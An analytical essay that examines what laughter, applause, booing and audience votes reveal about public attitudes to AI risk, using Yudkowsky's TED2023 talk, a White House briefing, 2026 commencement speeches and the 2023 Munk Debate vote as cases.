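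Leberecht also describes a private dinner on AI the next day, where the host asked about 150 guests to raise a hand if they were "only concerned" about AI. One did, and about half raised a hand for "only excited". If many of the guests had heard Yudkowsky, his warning hadn't ended their excitement, and some people in the hall may well have found him hard to believe. But nobody at the dinner was asked about the laughter, and the guests may not have been typical of the conference.

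None of the three written accounts by people at the conference mentions laughter during Yudkowsky's talk. Leberecht remembered "astonished faces". Cool Hunting described the talk as dire and reported applause for Brockman but no reaction to Yudkowsky. MediaPost's reporter noted a laugh earlier in the session, so he was paying attention to laughter. Perhaps the laughs during Yudkowsky's talk were fainter in the hall than on the recording, or seemed too ordinary to write down. Either would be a reason not to treat them as the main response to the talk.

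The best working assumption about the talk itself is that people laughed at lines structured like jokes, and that Yudkowsky didn't pause for them. This requires only that the talk had such lines, which the transcript confirms, and that he was short of time, which nobody disputes. Deliberate humour better explains the laugh in the interview. Some of the people laughing may also have been nervous, and laughter after the plain statements about death would be a reason to reconsider the assumption about the talk.

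### Research on nervous laughter

The classic evidence that nervous laughter exists is Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited 40 men and told each to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The other man was Milgram's accomplice, and the shocks were fake. Twenty-six of the men continued to 450 volts, the top of the scale. Fourteen of the 40 (35 per cent) showed definite signs of nervous laughter and smiling. Three had what Milgram called uncontrollable seizures, one of them so violent that he had to stop the session.

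Milgram had good reasons for calling this laughter nervous. Nothing funny was happening, he saw the men sweat, tremble and stutter, and in interviews afterwards they took pains to explain that they hadn't enjoyed hurting anyone. Someone judging the laughter in Yudkowsky's talk has no interviews with the audience and at best a few glimpses of faces, and many of his lines could pass for jokes.

The figure of 35 per cent doesn't apply to a conference audience either. Milgram's participants believed that they were injuring a man in the next room, while an experimenter beside them told them to continue. The TED audience was listening to a prediction. The study shows that distress can make people laugh, but not how often people laugh from distress during a frightening talk.

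Later researchers asked why an expression might contradict the feeling behind it. *Dimorphous Expressions of Positive Emotion*, by Oriana Aragón and colleagues (2015), studied people who look at an adorable baby and want to pinch its cheeks or growl at it. The paper proposed that an opposite expression helps people control a very strong emotion, and it reported preliminary evidence for this. Nervous laughter could work the same way, with a cheerful expression helping people control fear. But the experiments tested strong pleasure rather than fear, so they only lend this idea some plausibility.

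Even if some people at TED laughed from fear, a listener might not be able to tell. In *The Perception of Spontaneous and Volitional Laughter Across 21 Societies*, Gregory Bryant and colleagues (2018) played 36 recorded laughs to 884 people and asked whether each one was real or fake. The listeners were right between 56 and 69 per cent of the time, depending on the society, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They had only two answers to choose from and heard clean recordings of one woman laughing at a time. A laugh from a conference hall mixes many people's voices, and perhaps some are amused, some embarrassed and some just joining in. Knowing that a laugh was spontaneous wouldn't help much either, because fear and amusement can both produce one.

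Laughter is easier to judge when the people laughing are visible. In *why we should take laughter more seriously*, Scott goes through a joint press appearance by Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin laugh by laugh. The reporters had predicted that the meeting would be a disaster, and Yeltsin tells them that they are the disaster. Clinton is soon helpless with laughter, and Yeltsin starts laughing after him. Because both men are in view, Scott can say who laughed first and who joined in. A listener often can't tell this from a recording of 1,800 people in the dark.

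### How a laugh comes to be "nervous"

The laugh that MediaPost's reporter noted came during Brockman's conversation with Chris Anderson, the head of TED. Brockman said OpenAI had feared that people would mostly use its technology to produce misinformation and try to tip elections, but "the number-one thing was generating Viagra spam." The audience "laughed nervously" at this, the reporter wrote.

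Brockman's line is a standard joke. He raises a serious fear, extends it to elections and then ends with pills for erectile dysfunction. Unless his delivery was very odd, he invited the laugh, and amusement is enough to explain it. The reporter used the word "nervously" but described no other sign of nerves, such as a hesitant start, a strange pitch or people glancing at each other.

He may still have been right, since he was in the hall and could have noticed things that he left out. A joke about a danger can also release real tension, and the point of this one was that what people had feared from AI hadn't happened. But he had described the audience as anxious from the start, and he placed the joke soon after Anderson's question about the risk of "something truly terrible", so readers will easily accept that the laughter was anxious.

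His quotations suggest that he was not working from an exact record. He quotes Yudkowsky as saying "I think we all end up dead", but that sentence isn't in the transcript. In the nearest lines, Yudkowsky says that everyone is already dead and that he expects "that we all just die". The meaning is about the same, but if the writer reconstructed the words, he may have reconstructed the mood too.

Much the same could have happened to viewers of Yudkowsky's talk. One person who heard "nervous titters" was reminded of *Don't Look Up*, a satirical film about people who refuse to take an approaching comet seriously. Anyone who watches the talk with that film in mind may already expect the audience to dismiss the warning.

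A blind test would show how much of the nervousness is in the sound of the laughs. Someone could mix laughs from Brockman's and Yudkowsky's appearances with laughs from cheerful TED talks recorded in the same hall, then ask listeners who hear no words which ones sound nervous. If they can't pick out the laughs from the AI session, the label "nervous" came from the subject of the talks. If they can, someone should check that the microphones and sound mix were the same, since a difference in either could also let listeners tell the laughs apart.

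### Laughter at the White House

Three weeks before the TED talk, reporters at a White House briefing laughed during an exchange about Yudkowsky's prediction, according to the transcript (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 30 March 2023).

A reporter whom Jean-Pierre called Peter first asked whether the government would regulate AI, citing an open letter in which, he said, a thousand of the world's smartest people warned of its profound risks. She gave a long answer about existing policy, and the transcript marks no laughter. Without naming Yudkowsky, Peter then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was predicting that without an indefinite pause on AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?", and the transcript marks laughter.

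The laughter mark comes after the question, not after the quotation. "Does not sound good" is a comic understatement after a prediction of universal death, and Jean-Pierre, also laughing, responded to how Peter had said it: "Your delivery, Peter, is quite -- it's quite something." The room was probably already in a light mood, since the question just before Peter's turn was about whether the president would throw the first pitch at a baseball game.

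More laughter followed when she called his account dramatic. Peter asked whether anything was more dramatic than "literally everyone on Earth will die", and this time the "(Laughter.)" mark comes directly after Yudkowsky's words. The full exchange suggests that reporters were laughing at a colleague who was using the warning for comic effect. Someone who quoted only that line and the mark could present them as proof that the White House press corps laughed at a warning of extinction.

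Peter asked both questions within a few minutes, and only the second, which had a punchline, got a laugh. The punchline may not be the only reason, because the second question also contained a much more extreme claim. Peter said that it "sounds crazy", and then asked whether it was. Some of the reporters may have laughed because they agreed that it sounded crazy, and others because they enjoyed the understatement, but the transcript doesn't show who laughed for which reason.

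The laughter made it easier for Jean-Pierre to leave the subject. She told Peter five times that a comprehensive process existed or was under way, but never said whether she thought the prediction was crazy. After the last laugh, she thanked him for the drama and took the next question. Friendly laughter can therefore help an official avoid an answer, whatever the people laughing think about the risk.

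### Altman's joke and Yudkowsky's complaint

In his TED talk, Yudkowsky complained that some of the people leading the development of AI had spent the past decade "not denying that creating a superintelligence might kill everyone, but joking about it". He named nobody, but a remark by Sam Altman closely fits the description.

Altman made the remark in June 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had not yet co-founded OpenAI. Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm says we're in* (2015) reported on his on-stage interview with Mike Curtis, an Airbnb executive, at the company's Open Air conference. According to the report, as quoted in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015), Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime there would be great companies.

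No transcript or news report seems to record whether anyone laughed. The remark is evidence that a future leader of the field joked about the danger, but it should not go into a list of audience reactions until someone has checked the video.

The quotation still circulates, often without its second half. In the slightly different version in Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world*, Altman says "sort of lead to the end of the world" and the great companies are built on serious machine learning. The article argues that the missing half turns a prediction of doom into an acknowledgement that the technology brings benefits and responsibilities. That reading is too generous, because "in the meantime" only places the great companies before the end and doesn't retract the prediction. The second half does restore the joke, which moves from catastrophe to business much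 as Brockman's later joke moved from elections to spam.

Altman took the risk at least somewhat seriously. In the same interview he said that if he were President Obama he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research, and Galef reports that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. A defender could say a joke was a good way to raise a strange subject with an audience that had come to hear about start-ups.

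Yudkowsky objected that people admitted AI might kill everyone, joked about it and kept building AI anyway. He didn't accuse them of denying the danger, so this defence doesn't answer his complaint. He joked about the danger too, and got at least one laugh with a silly face minutes after saying that he expected everyone to die, but he was asking governments to stop the work.

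## Reading applause and standing ovations

Viewers disagreed about the laughter during Yudkowsky's talk, but several said that most of the audience clapped at the end and many people stood. To judge whether an ovation means the audience sided with the speaker, we need to know what makes crowds clap. Much of the research on that is based on political speeches.

### How speakers prompt applause

Clapping takes some coordination, because people don't want to interrupt the speaker or feel foolish clapping alone. *Public speaking and audience responses* (Atkinson, 1984) reports preliminary observations of how speakers at public meetings help audiences coordinate. *Claps and Claptrap* (Bull, 2016), a review of the research, explains that Atkinson started from conversation, where people can usually tell when the other person is about to finish. An audience can do the same if the speaker builds a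 sentence with a predictable end.

One such sentence uses a list of three. When Tony Blair told the Labour Party's 1996 conference that his priorities were "education, education and education", the audience could tell from the "and" that the third item was the last. Another uses a contrast, as in Blair's promise of health care "based on need not wealth". Contrasts work best when the two halves match in form and length. Atkinson thought that content mattered too. In one sample of applauded lines that used such devices, he found that 95 per cent praised particular people, praised "us" or criticised "them".

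Atkinson selected his extracts, so they may not represent speeches in general. In *Generating applause* (1986), Heritage and Greatbatch addressed this by analysing 476 speeches, which Bull describes as all those televised from the British Conservative, Labour and Liberal conferences of 1981. Contrasts preceded 33.2 per cent of the collective applause during the speeches, and lists preceded 12.6 per cent. Seven devices, including these two, together preceded 68 per cent.

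Those percentages don't give the chance that a well-built line will get applause, because they leave out the well-built lines that got none. Attacks on opponents allow a better comparison, since audiences applauded 71 per cent of those that used one of the seven devices and 29 per cent of those that didn't. Speakers may save their best phrasing for lines they expect to be popular, which would explain some of the gap. However, Heritage and Greatbatch found that the link between phrasing and applause largely held regardless of how popular the message was.

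Delivery also made a large difference. For lines that used one of the devices, Heritage and Greatbatch noted whether the speaker looked at the audience near the end, spoke louder, varied pitch or rhythm, or gestured. Audiences applauded over half of the lines with two or more of these features, a quarter of those with one and fewer than 5 per cent of those with none.

The amount of applause during a talk on AI depends on the speaker's skill as well as the audience's opinions. A practised optimist could get more of it than a blunt pessimist, even from people who agree with the pessimist. Exact figures from party conferences won't carry over to AI talks, since most people at a party conference already support the party and everyone expects them to clap.

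Applause that the speaker didn't invite is more informative. In 15 British conference speeches, Bull and a colleague judged 14 per cent of the applause to be uninvited. Three-quarters of it followed a rhetorical device the speaker delivered as if he meant to go on, so the audience may have misread the signal. The rest, about 3.5 per cent of all applause, followed no rhetorical device. In Bull's example, Blair's audience started clapping partway through a sentence, just after he mentioned the right to join a trade union. The Labour Party grew out of the unions, and nothing in his phrasing or delivery invited applause, so the audience was probably clapping for the right itself.

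Mistimed applause is not necessarily an interruption, because loose timing is common. According to The Psychologist, in six speeches by British party leaders, on average only 61 per cent of the applause was fully synchronised with the speech.

### How clapping spreads and how booing starts

Once a few people clap, others join in partly because they hear clapping. Mann, Faria and colleagues (2013) measured this at the University of Leeds in *The dynamics of audience applause*. They filmed 107 students in six groups of 13 to 20 and recorded when each student started and stopped clapping. Each group watched two seven-minute presentations on biology. On average, the first clap came 2.1 seconds after the presentation ended, the last person joined in 2.9 seconds later, and the applause lasted 6.1 seconds in all.

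The researchers then compared several mathematical models of how clapping starts. In the one that fitted best, each silent person's chance of starting depends on how much of the audience has already started:

rate of starting = 2.15 per second × share of the audience that has started

When one person in a group of 20 is clapping, each of the others starts at a rate of about 0.11 per second. A particular person would take about nine seconds to join in at that rate, but because any of the 19 could be next, the second person starts clapping after about half a second on average. The rate rises with each new clapper. Neighbours had no extra influence, probably because people were responding to the volume of clapping in the room. People also stopped mainly because others had stopped, although the number of claps they had already made had a small effect.

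Mann and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with the same settings. In most runs each person clapped 9 to 15 times on average, but in some the average was over 30. Applause for one talk can therefore last twice as long as for another that the audience liked equally. The simulated audience had only 20 people, and chance might matter less among the 1,800 at TED.

The experiment can't show why people applaud in the first place, because the researchers told the students to clap at the end, explaining that the presenters were volunteers. It also didn't cover standing ovations. Standing may well spread in a similar way, and people have another reason to stand once the row in front blocks their view of the stage.

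Clayman (1993), in *Booing*, found that people tend to start applauding promptly and independently, but to wait for others before they boo. The applause finding seems to conflict with the Leeds result, but Mann and colleagues modelled only what happened after the first clap. Applause can also sound like a single burst even though people are copying each other, if everyone joins within about three seconds.

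Clayman's recordings included US presidential debates, debates in Congress, television talk shows and British conference speeches. The booing in them often followed another audience noise, such as applause. Scienceline's *Televised Debates* gives his example of the 1988 debates between George Bush and Michael Dukakis, where hissing and booing began a few seconds after applause for Bush's sharper lines. Clayman's explanation is that opponents don't want anyone to think the whole room agrees, so their boos are partly a reply to the people clapping.

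Because people are reluctant to boo first, applause without boos doesn't show that everyone approved. Boos also aren't always aimed at the speaker. In 11 speeches from the 2012 US presidential campaign, Bull and a colleague counted 48 instances of booing, and in 45 of them the audience was siding with the speaker against an opponent.

### Four reasons to clap

People may clap at the end of a talk out of courtesy, or because they admire the speaker, agree with the claim, or support the action the speaker proposes. Yudkowsky claimed that AI is on course to kill everyone, and he proposed an international ban on large training runs, enforced even at the risk of armed conflict between countries.

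A listener could think Yudkowsky brave and sincere but wrong. Another could accept his claim but reject the ban, perhaps because they doubt that governments would keep to it or because they fear the conflict it might cause more.

The timing of applause helps to distinguish these reasons. Applause after "thank you" is consistent with all four and may be only courtesy. The only applause marked in Harris's talk comes there, as does the only applause marked in the transcript of Yudkowsky's interview. Applause that interrupts a speaker's claim, like the applause for Blair's remark about unions, is better evidence of agreement with that claim. Clapping just after Yudkowsky proposed a ban would therefore be better evidence that the TED audience supported it than applause at the end.

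### The ovations at TED2023

In his demonstration, Brockman had ChatGPT invent a vegetarian meal and send a tweet about it. He presented what Cool Hunting called an "exceedingly promotional and sunny view of AI". The audience applauded, and a handful of people stood. Later in the same session, Yudkowsky called for a ban on the kind of training that produces such systems, and the audience then gave a standing ovation that viewers called enthusiastic.

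Applause alone can't show that the TED audience agreed with either speaker. If it could, the audience would have endorsed both OpenAI's plans and a ban on large training runs in one morning. It is hard to support both, although the two messages are partly compatible, since a person can enjoy ChatGPT and fear what companies will build next. Different people may have clapped for each speaker, but the accounts don't establish that.

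One fair reply is that the size of an ovation is still informative. Almost everyone claps at the end of a talk, but standing takes more effort and people don't do it for every speaker. If only a handful stood for Brockman and many stood for Yudkowsky, courtesy can't explain the difference.

The two accounts don't yet support an exact comparison. A reporter at the conference described the response to Brockman, while people watching a recording described the response to Yudkowsky. "A handful" is a rough count, and "enthusiastic" is a judgement of mood. A proper comparison would count the people standing in wide shots of the same seats, taken at the same interval after each talk ended. It would include the other speakers in the session, because Yudkowsky's ovation would be ordinary if the audience stood for most of them. It would also account for how soon the host began speaking, since applause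 often stops when someone starts to talk.

Even a large, well-measured difference in applause could come from admiration rather than agreement. Yudkowsky told the audience that he had spent two decades on a problem and failed, while Brockman was demonstrating a product. Separating the two explanations would require TED talks whose speakers described a personal struggle without making an alarming claim, and others that made an equally alarming claim without the personal story. If audiences stood as readily for the first group as for Yudkowsky, his ovation would be weak evidence of what his audience thought about AI.

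Viewers interpreted the ovation for Yudkowsky in different ways. One found it hopeful, saying people were applauding him for trying to save humanity. Another was disturbed that an audience would clap so enthusiastically for a dire warning, and asked how to keep such occasions serious. A third guessed that people stood because he seemed genuine, since he spoke bluntly, showed raw emotion and didn't appear to be seeking status. A fourth thought the reception was much better than being ignored but still far from being followed.

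The third viewer's explanation is the most plausible because people could respond to the speaker's sincerity within six minutes, whereas accepting his conclusion would have meant changing their minds about the whole industry. It also fits the show of hands at the next day's dinner, where far more guests said they were only excited about AI than only concerned.

The hopeful viewer may be partly right as well, since applauding someone for trying to save humanity suggests a belief that humanity may be in danger. As for the disturbed viewer, a TED audience has few other ways to respond, and silence after a speaker says thank you would seem hostile, so even a frightened audience would probably clap. The applause may also have affected all four viewers' opinions of the speaker, since Stewart (2018) reported that applause and cheering influenced how much people liked a candidate in a debate.

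### Booing at graduation ceremonies in 2026

In May 2026 graduates at several American universities booed speakers who brought up AI. News reports identify the lines they booed, so these cases are easier to interpret than a closing ovation.

The clearest example comes from the University of Central Florida, where Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, spoke on 8 May. According to WTOP News' *Graduates are booing pep talks on AI at college commencements* (2026), an Associated Press report, the audience booed when she called the rise of AI "the next industrial revolution". The graduates cheered when she said that AI had not been a factor in people's lives only a few years ago, then jeered when she added that it was now "in the palm of our hand". A general dislike of Caulfield can't explain the cheer, so they were responding to AI, or at least to hearing it praised at their graduation.

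KVPR's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026), an NPR report, says that the boos for Caulfield started almost immediately. Clayman says booing usually needs time to build, so a prompt start would suggest that many graduates were ready to boo without waiting for others to start. Someone should time the delay on the recording before relying on this, because a reporter's "almost immediately" could mean several seconds.

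The next day, graduates at Middle Tennessee State University booed the record executive Scott Borchetta for saying that AI was "rewriting production as we sit here". He told them to deal with it. Because the line was about music, some graduates may have been defending human musicians and others their own prospects.

An audience of about 10,000 graduates at the University of Arizona repeatedly booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on 15 May. Some boos came when he said that AI would touch every profession and every relationship, and others when he said that the question was whether the graduates would help shape it. Olivia Malone, a graduate who was there, told the Associated Press that people around her were also shouting "Epstein files!", because Schmidt's name appears in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Measuring the total booing during his speech would therefore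 mix complaints about AI with complaints about Epstein.

Two other cases are weaker evidence of what graduates think about AI. At Glendale Community College in Arizona, the audience booed when the college president blamed a new AI system for reading out the wrong names. They would probably have booed any excuse for the mistake. At Marquette University in Milwaukee, students had petitioned against the choice of Chris Duffey, who works on AI at the software company Adobe, as speaker. Mint's *Graduating students may ‘boo’ every mention of AI* (2026), an opinion column, says the livestream picked up mild booing as he began to speak. Those boos were for the choice of speaker, since he had barely said anything.

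Crowds also cheered and applauded remarks about AI that season. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, got big cheers at Carnegie Mellon University for saying that AI had started there. This was praise for "us", which Atkinson found audiences applauding decades earlier, so it would be a mistake to count the cheers as support for AI. At Harvard's Class Day, the comedian Ronny Chieng told students that their generation's mission was to "destroy AI". *Ronny Chieng says what everyone’s thinking about AI at Harvard* (General, 2026) describes loud applause for his repeated attacks on AI and links to the recording. Although Chieng's line sounds closer to Yudkowsky's position than anything else graduates heard that spring, he was mocking speakers who tell students to master AI, and Bull lists ridicule of a shared target among the things that invite applause.

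The graduates' explanations were mostly about work and fairness. Malone said her university discouraged students from using AI and penalised them for it, then brought in a champion of AI to address them. Sami Wargo, who joined in the booing at Marquette, had applied for about 30 jobs without getting one. NPR interviewed two other students about the boos, though neither described being at these ceremonies. They also cited harm to the environment and minority communities, and the enrichment of billionaires. None of the four mentioned AI escaping human control or killing everyone.

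Four people can't represent stadiums full of graduates, and reporters writing about careers may not have asked them about anything else. Some of those who booed may fear a catastrophe as well as unemployment. But they booed promotion of AI and advice to adapt, and anger about jobs is enough to explain that response. In an earlier case, Fonseca (2024) reported in *Festival crowd boos at video of conference speakers* that a cinema audience at the South by Southwest festival in Texas booed a video promoting AI before a film premiere. Concern for artists' livelihoods might similarly explain that reaction, but the booing alone doesn't establish the motive.

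The ovation for Yudkowsky in 2023 and the booing of Schmidt in 2026 don't belong on a single timeline of growing fear. The TED audience applauded a man who wanted to stop AI because it might kill everyone, while the graduates booed people who told them to make the best of AI. A graduate who wants AI kept out of entry-level jobs could boo Schmidt and still find Yudkowsky's prediction absurd.

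## Checking the audience vote at the 2023 Munk Debate

A vote should be easier to interpret than applause or booing, because everyone answers the same question and someone counts the answers. At the Munk Debate on AI on 22 June 2023, the opening vote worked, but the closing vote apparently failed.

Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement, followed by rebuttals, about 40 minutes of open discussion, and closing summaries. Von Wendt (2023) gives the fullest account of the voting in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He called himself heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark and had expected them to win easily.

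At the start, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it. The organisers also asked whether people might change their minds, and 92 per cent said yes. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, called this extraordinary and possibly a record for the series.

### Conflicting reports of the second vote

According to von Wendt, the voting system apparently broke down at the end, and the organisers later asked people for their votes by email. An attendee also reported that the voting page wouldn't load, and expected that far fewer people had voted the second time. The number of email replies is unknown. People who replied by email had time to talk to friends or read about the debate first, so their votes may reflect more than what they heard in the hall.

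Von Wendt skipped to the end of the video first and reported a second result of 61 per cent to 39. A reader of his post then copied totals of 64 to 36 from the organisers' updated web page and said the opponents had won with a gain of 4 points. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, also gives the gain as 4 points. But the results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), now gives the swing as minus 3 per cent and lists the opponents as winners.

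Rounding can explain the difference between a 3-point and a 4-point change. If support fell from 67.4 per cent to 63.6, the totals would round to 67 and 64, which are 3 points apart, but the actual change of 3.8 points would round to 4. Rounding can't explain 61 to 39, which would be a change of about 6 points. Perhaps that was an early count of the emailed votes, or someone made a mistake.

Munk Debates has shown the wrong figures before. In November 2018 it held a debate on populism between Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and the commentator David Frum. HuffPost Canada (2018) reported that the organisers were using real-time electronic voting for the first time, after years of paper ballots. At the end, the operator displayed a slide with 57 per cent to 43, which seemed to show that Bannon had won over about half the room. The slide showed how many people had said at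 the start that they were open to changing their minds. The correct result was 28 per cent for Bannon's motion and 72 against, almost the same as before the debate. The organisers corrected the result on their website and emailed it to their 50,000 members.

That mistake is a good reason to trust a later correction over a number shown at the end of a video, and not to treat the organisers' count as certain.

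In a 28 June notice about an article in The Hub, a Canadian news site, Munk Debates (2023) said that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. Griffiths, who moderated the debate, was also The Hub's executive director, so the article probably relied on the same count as the 3-point figure rather than independently confirming it.

Bengio seems to have read von Wendt's post, because a comment under it corrects "my 10 to 50% estimate". Von Wendt had presented this as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe, but according to the comment it was a probability of superhuman AI, taken from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. The comment doesn't dispute the 61 to 39 result, but that doesn't confirm it, because Bengio may have had no better information about the vote.

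The best-supported result is therefore 64 to 36, because it comes from the organisers who collected the votes and agrees with the swing they still publish. But the missing replies make it a poor measure of what the whole audience thought.

### How many people changed their minds

The claim that only 3 per cent changed their opinions confuses net change with gross change. To see why, suppose that the same people voted both times. Let *a* be the percentage of the audience who moved from supporting the motion to opposing it, and *b* the percentage who moved the other way. Support fell by 3 points, so:

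*a* − *b* = 3

The total percentage who switched is *a* + *b*, or 3 + 2*b*. Only 33 per cent opposed the motion at the start, so *b* can be anything from 0 to 33, and the total can be anything from 3 to 69 per cent.

| Moved to supporting (*b*) | Moved to opposing (*a*) | Total who switched |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 5% | 8% | 13% |
| 10% | 13% | 23% |
| 33% | 36% | 69% |

The last row gives the same totals, though it is absurd as a description of a real audience, because every opponent would have become a supporter while more than half the supporters became opponents. "Only 3 percent" is the lowest possible figure, and it is correct only if nobody moved towards Bengio and Tegmark.

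At least one viewer moved towards Bengio. In a comment on von Wendt's post, this viewer said that LeCun and Mitchell had the best points, but ones the viewer already knew and agreed with, while Bengio had offered something new. If a few dozen people in the hall reacted the same way, the net figure would not show it.

The same confusion affects how people interpret the 92 per cent who said they might change their minds. Another reader of von Wendt's post concluded that most of them hadn't. That may be true, but we can't tell from a 3-point net change. The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, wrote that between 3 and 25 per cent of spectators typically switch sides at a Munk Debate. It seems to have used net changes too. In its example, a 2016 debate, the 6 per cent of the audience that one side supposedly convinced was the difference between the two totals.

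Gross change is easy to measure by asking people directly. After the 2018 debate, 88 per cent of online viewers told Munk Debates that their opinions hadn't changed, which suggests that up to 12 per cent had changed theirs in some way. The net change in the hall that night was about zero.

### Who replied to the email

The calculation above assumes that the same people voted twice, which almost certainly isn't true of the 2023 debate. If one side was more likely to answer the email, the result could move by 3 points without anyone changing their mind.

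Suppose 2,000 people voted at the start, 1,340 for the motion and 660 against. Nobody changes their mind, but 35 per cent of the supporters and 40 per cent of the opponents answer the email. That gives 469 votes for the motion and 264 against, or 64 per cent to 36 per cent, which matches the published result.

This would happen if opponents were only about 14 per cent more likely to reply than supporters. To produce 61 to 39 in the same way, they would need to be about 30 per cent more likely. A difference of 14 per cent wouldn't be surprising. People who thought their side had done well, or who had enjoyed seeing two famous scientists contradicted, might be keener to vote.

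Supporters may have been keener instead, since someone worried about human extinction has a strong reason to answer. In that case the published result would hide part of the shift. If 40 per cent of those who supported the motion after the debate replied, and 35 per cent of those who opposed it, a result of 64 to 36 would mean that the whole audience was split about 61 to 39. (The match with von Wendt's figure is a coincidence.)

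Nobody can say how serious this problem is without knowing how many people replied. Even if half the original voters replied and 64 per cent of those who replied supported the motion, support among all the original voters could be anywhere from 32 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply opposed it, to 82 per cent, if they all supported it. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone can't rule either out.

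Gene Epstein writes in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that his New York debate series, the Soho Forum, automatically rejects votes from anyone who voted only once. This stops a change in who votes from looking like a change of opinion, although the people who vote twice may still differ from the rest of the audience.

If Munk Debates kept the individual votes and can pair each person's first vote with their second, it could still do the same by publishing just four numbers: how many people supported the motion both times, how many opposed it both times, and how many switched in each direction.

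### How much of the shift could be chance

Several people who discussed the result suggested that 3 points could be random error. Whether they are right depends mainly on the number of replies. Suppose again that 2,000 people voted at the start and that nobody changed their mind, but this time a random selection of *n* people answered the email. The share of supporters among them would usually differ a little from 67 per cent. The typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is:

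standard error = √[(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ *n*) × (2,000 − *n*) ÷ 1,999]

The last part of the formula shrinks the error to zero as *n* approaches 2,000, because chance can't affect who replies if everyone does. The table gives the results for four hypothetical numbers of replies.

| Replies | Standard error | Chance of a gap of at least 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | about 51% |
| 300 | 2.5 points | about 23% |
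| 500 | 1.8 points | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | under 1% |

Chance could easily explain the shift if there were a few hundred replies or fewer, but would be unlikely to explain it if there were a thousand. The starting figure of 2,000 is also invented, but it is reasonable for a Munk Debate. CNW (2016), a press release service, put the audience at the 2016 debate at three thousand.

One reader suggested that chance may also have affected the result because the least decided people voted almost at random. The effect would be small. If all 2,000 people voted twice and 300 of them tossed a coin each time, the total for the motion would typically change by about 12 votes, or 0.6 points. A change of 3 points would take 60 votes.

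The table is also based on the assumption that the people who replied were a random selection, but they chose whether to reply. More replies would reduce random error but would not correct for one side being keener to reply. Ten thousand replies would be just as misleading if opponents were 14 per cent more likely to send them.

None of these calculations applies to people outside the hall. A margin of error for Toronto or Canada would require a random sample of people who live there, but a debate audience is limited to people who want to come and can pay. According to iNFOnews.ca, tickets for the 2018 debate cost up to $100, and some resellers were asking several times as much. People who pay to spend an evening at a debate on AI risk may be more worried about it than most, or just more interested.

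### How the opponents won with 36 per cent

LeCun and Mitchell won because Munk Debates gives the win to the side with the larger gain in audience support. Their share of the vote rose only from 33 to 36 per cent, and almost two-thirds of the recorded votes still supported the motion. An even smaller minority won in 2016, when CNW reported that support for the motion that Donald Trump could make America great again rose from 14 to 20 per cent.

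This rule makes sense for judging debaters, because it doesn't reward a team for arriving with a popular opinion. But it favours the side that starts with fewer supporters. Suppose both teams in 2023 were equally persuasive, and 9 per cent of each side switched. The motion's supporters would lose 9 per cent of 67, about 6 points, and gain 9 per cent of 33, about 3. LeCun and Mitchell would win by 3 points because twice as many people could switch to their side.

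So even if the 3-point shift was real, it doesn't show that the opponents argued better. To show that, they would have had to persuade a larger share of Bengio and Tegmark's supporters than they lost of their own supporters.

Epstein would have called the result a tie, since he regards margins below 5 per cent as "really dead heats", partly because some people may vote tactically. He still gives the winner of such a debate the prize, a Tootsie Roll.

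One supporter of the motion thought the size of the margin didn't matter. He compared the debate to telling people that their building is on fire. If a discussion follows and even a few more of them decide to stay inside, the warning has failed. This is a reasonable standard for someone trying to raise the alarm, but applying it requires knowing that people changed their minds, which the emailed vote can't establish.

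### The hands behind the stage

The video of the debate also includes a show of hands. Von Wendt counted the raised hands among the people visible behind the stage and found almost a tie. He added that Griffiths, judging by his words as moderator, couldn't see a clear majority for either side. Von Wendt concluded that the real shift might have been larger than the published one.

The show of hands has an important advantage over the emailed vote because it took place in the hall. Voters didn't have to open an email and had no time to read about the debate first. Von Wendt also had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since a tie would have been worse for the side he supported.

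The main weakness is the lack of an earlier count of the same seats. People behind the stage may have been evenly divided from the start, even though the whole audience was 67 to 33. Friends tend to sit together and agree, and organisers may give some blocks of seats to students or guests. People may also be less willing to raise a hand on camera, a few metres from the debaters, than to vote privately.

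The number of hands also matters, and von Wendt didn't report it. If 20 people randomly selected from an audience split 64 to 36 had raised their hands, supporters would fail to win a majority about one time in seven. With 100 people, that would happen well under one time in a hundred. But the people behind the stage weren't randomly selected, so even 100 hands could be misleading.

If the whole audience really was tied, support would have fallen by 17 points. Equal persuasion could not explain a fall that large, because half of each side would have had to switch, so LeCun and Mitchell would clearly have been the more persuasive team. A single count of a few visible rows is too little evidence for such a large effect, but together with Griffiths's uncertainty it is a reason not to rely on the 64 per cent figure.

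Two people could improve on von Wendt's count without much effort. Working separately, each could pause the video when the most hands were up, count both sides and the people who raised no hand, and look for any earlier show of hands from the same seats.

### Explanations for the shift

People offered several explanations for why the audience moved towards LeCun and Mitchell. Von Wendt's main one, which he called highly speculative, was that the two disagreed with each other. LeCun accepted that machines could become more intelligent than people, but said that engineers would keep them docile. Mitchell thought that AI would remain below human level for a long time and that the threat was science fiction. Bengio and Tegmark held almost identical views. LeCun therefore seemed to hold a middle position, which an unsure listener might find comfortable.

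If this is right, we would expect most of the people who switched to give LeCun's reasons. But a team whose members disagree can also lose votes, since a listener may notice that LeCun expected the machines that Mitchell dismissed. Voters could not support one opponent without the other.

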